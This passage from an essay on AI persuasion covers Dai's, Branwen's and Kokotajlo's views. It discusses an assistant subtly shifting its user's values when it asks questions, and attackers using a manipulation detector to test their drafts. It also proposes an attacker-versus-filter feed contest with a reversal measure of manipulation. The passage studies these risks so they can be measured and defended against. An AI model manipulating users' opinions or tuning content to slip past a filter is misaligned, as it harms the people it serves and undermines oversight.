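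They don't help someone who is unsure what to believe. An AI safety researcher who commented on Dai's post hoped that people could protect themselves by reasoning explicitly about what they endorse, which should alert them when a quick reaction is wrong. Dai thought people might reach good answers this way with enough time and friendly discussion, but that such reasoning often fails in the short term. People can also make the same mistake in both their gut feelings and their careful thinking, as when they look for reasons to believe what suits them.

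In *Guardian Angels*, by contrast, Branwen argues that imitating one person and checking with them often is a much easier problem than aligning AI in general, which nobody knows how to do. Mathematical results on this kind of learning give an upper limit on the number of mistakes the imitator makes. The agent also only has to keep any drift in the person's values slow enough not to matter much within one lifetime.

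This is a strong reply for choices that the user understands. But the mathematical limits count departures from the user's answers, so they don't protect the user once *δ* has distorted those answers. Dai raised the related problem that an AI may not know how to ask for help without influencing the person it asks, as happened mildly in the interviews described earlier.

A builder could measure how much an agent's questions influence users by having two independently designed agents question the same people for several months. If the instructions people gave the two agents stayed similar, the questioning would look safe. If the instructions given to each agent drifted towards that agent's suggestions, frequent questions would be another source of influence.

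### Whether defences keep pace

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, with the overall shift favouring persuasion, but not by a huge amount. When Dai asked which defences these were, Kokotajlo named debate as a possible one and Wikipedia and searchable records of past conversations as existing aids, but mostly agreed with Dai about the long run. The post also says attackers might pull ahead because they can learn continuously from a whole population.

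Some improvements in defence will also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example that both attackers and defenders can use tools that find weaknesses in software. A good manipulation detector would have the same problem, since posters could use it to test their drafts.

Computer security research suggests an experiment that could settle the question. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended systems under the same conditions. When defenders also had to keep services running to succeed, their success rate did not differ reliably from the attackers' rate of breaking in. The paper concludes that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage, though the contests left out the old systems and slow repairs found in real organisations.

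A similar contest for feeds would give both sides the same LLM and computing budget. One copy would select posts to shift volunteers' opinions on a minor local question, and the other would filter those posts. The filter would lose points for removing useful posts, just as the security defenders lost points for letting services fail.

Such a contest would need a measure of manipulation. One option is to ask for people's opinions before the feed (*o*₀) and after it (*o*₁), then show them the full set of posts, including those the attacker left out, and ask again (*o*₂). The share of the change that they take back is

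reversal = (*o*₁ − *o*₂) / (*o*₁ − *o*₀)

If someone moves from 50 to 60 and then back to 53, the reversal is 70 per cent. The measure would miss some manipulation, because people tend to keep their first impressions, but a defender could still be trained on it.

The researchers would then repeat the contest with stronger models on both sides. If more of the reversible change got past the filter each time, the attacker's advantage would be growing, and better models alone would not make user-side agents work. If the amount stayed level or fell, the main obstacles would be access, data and money.
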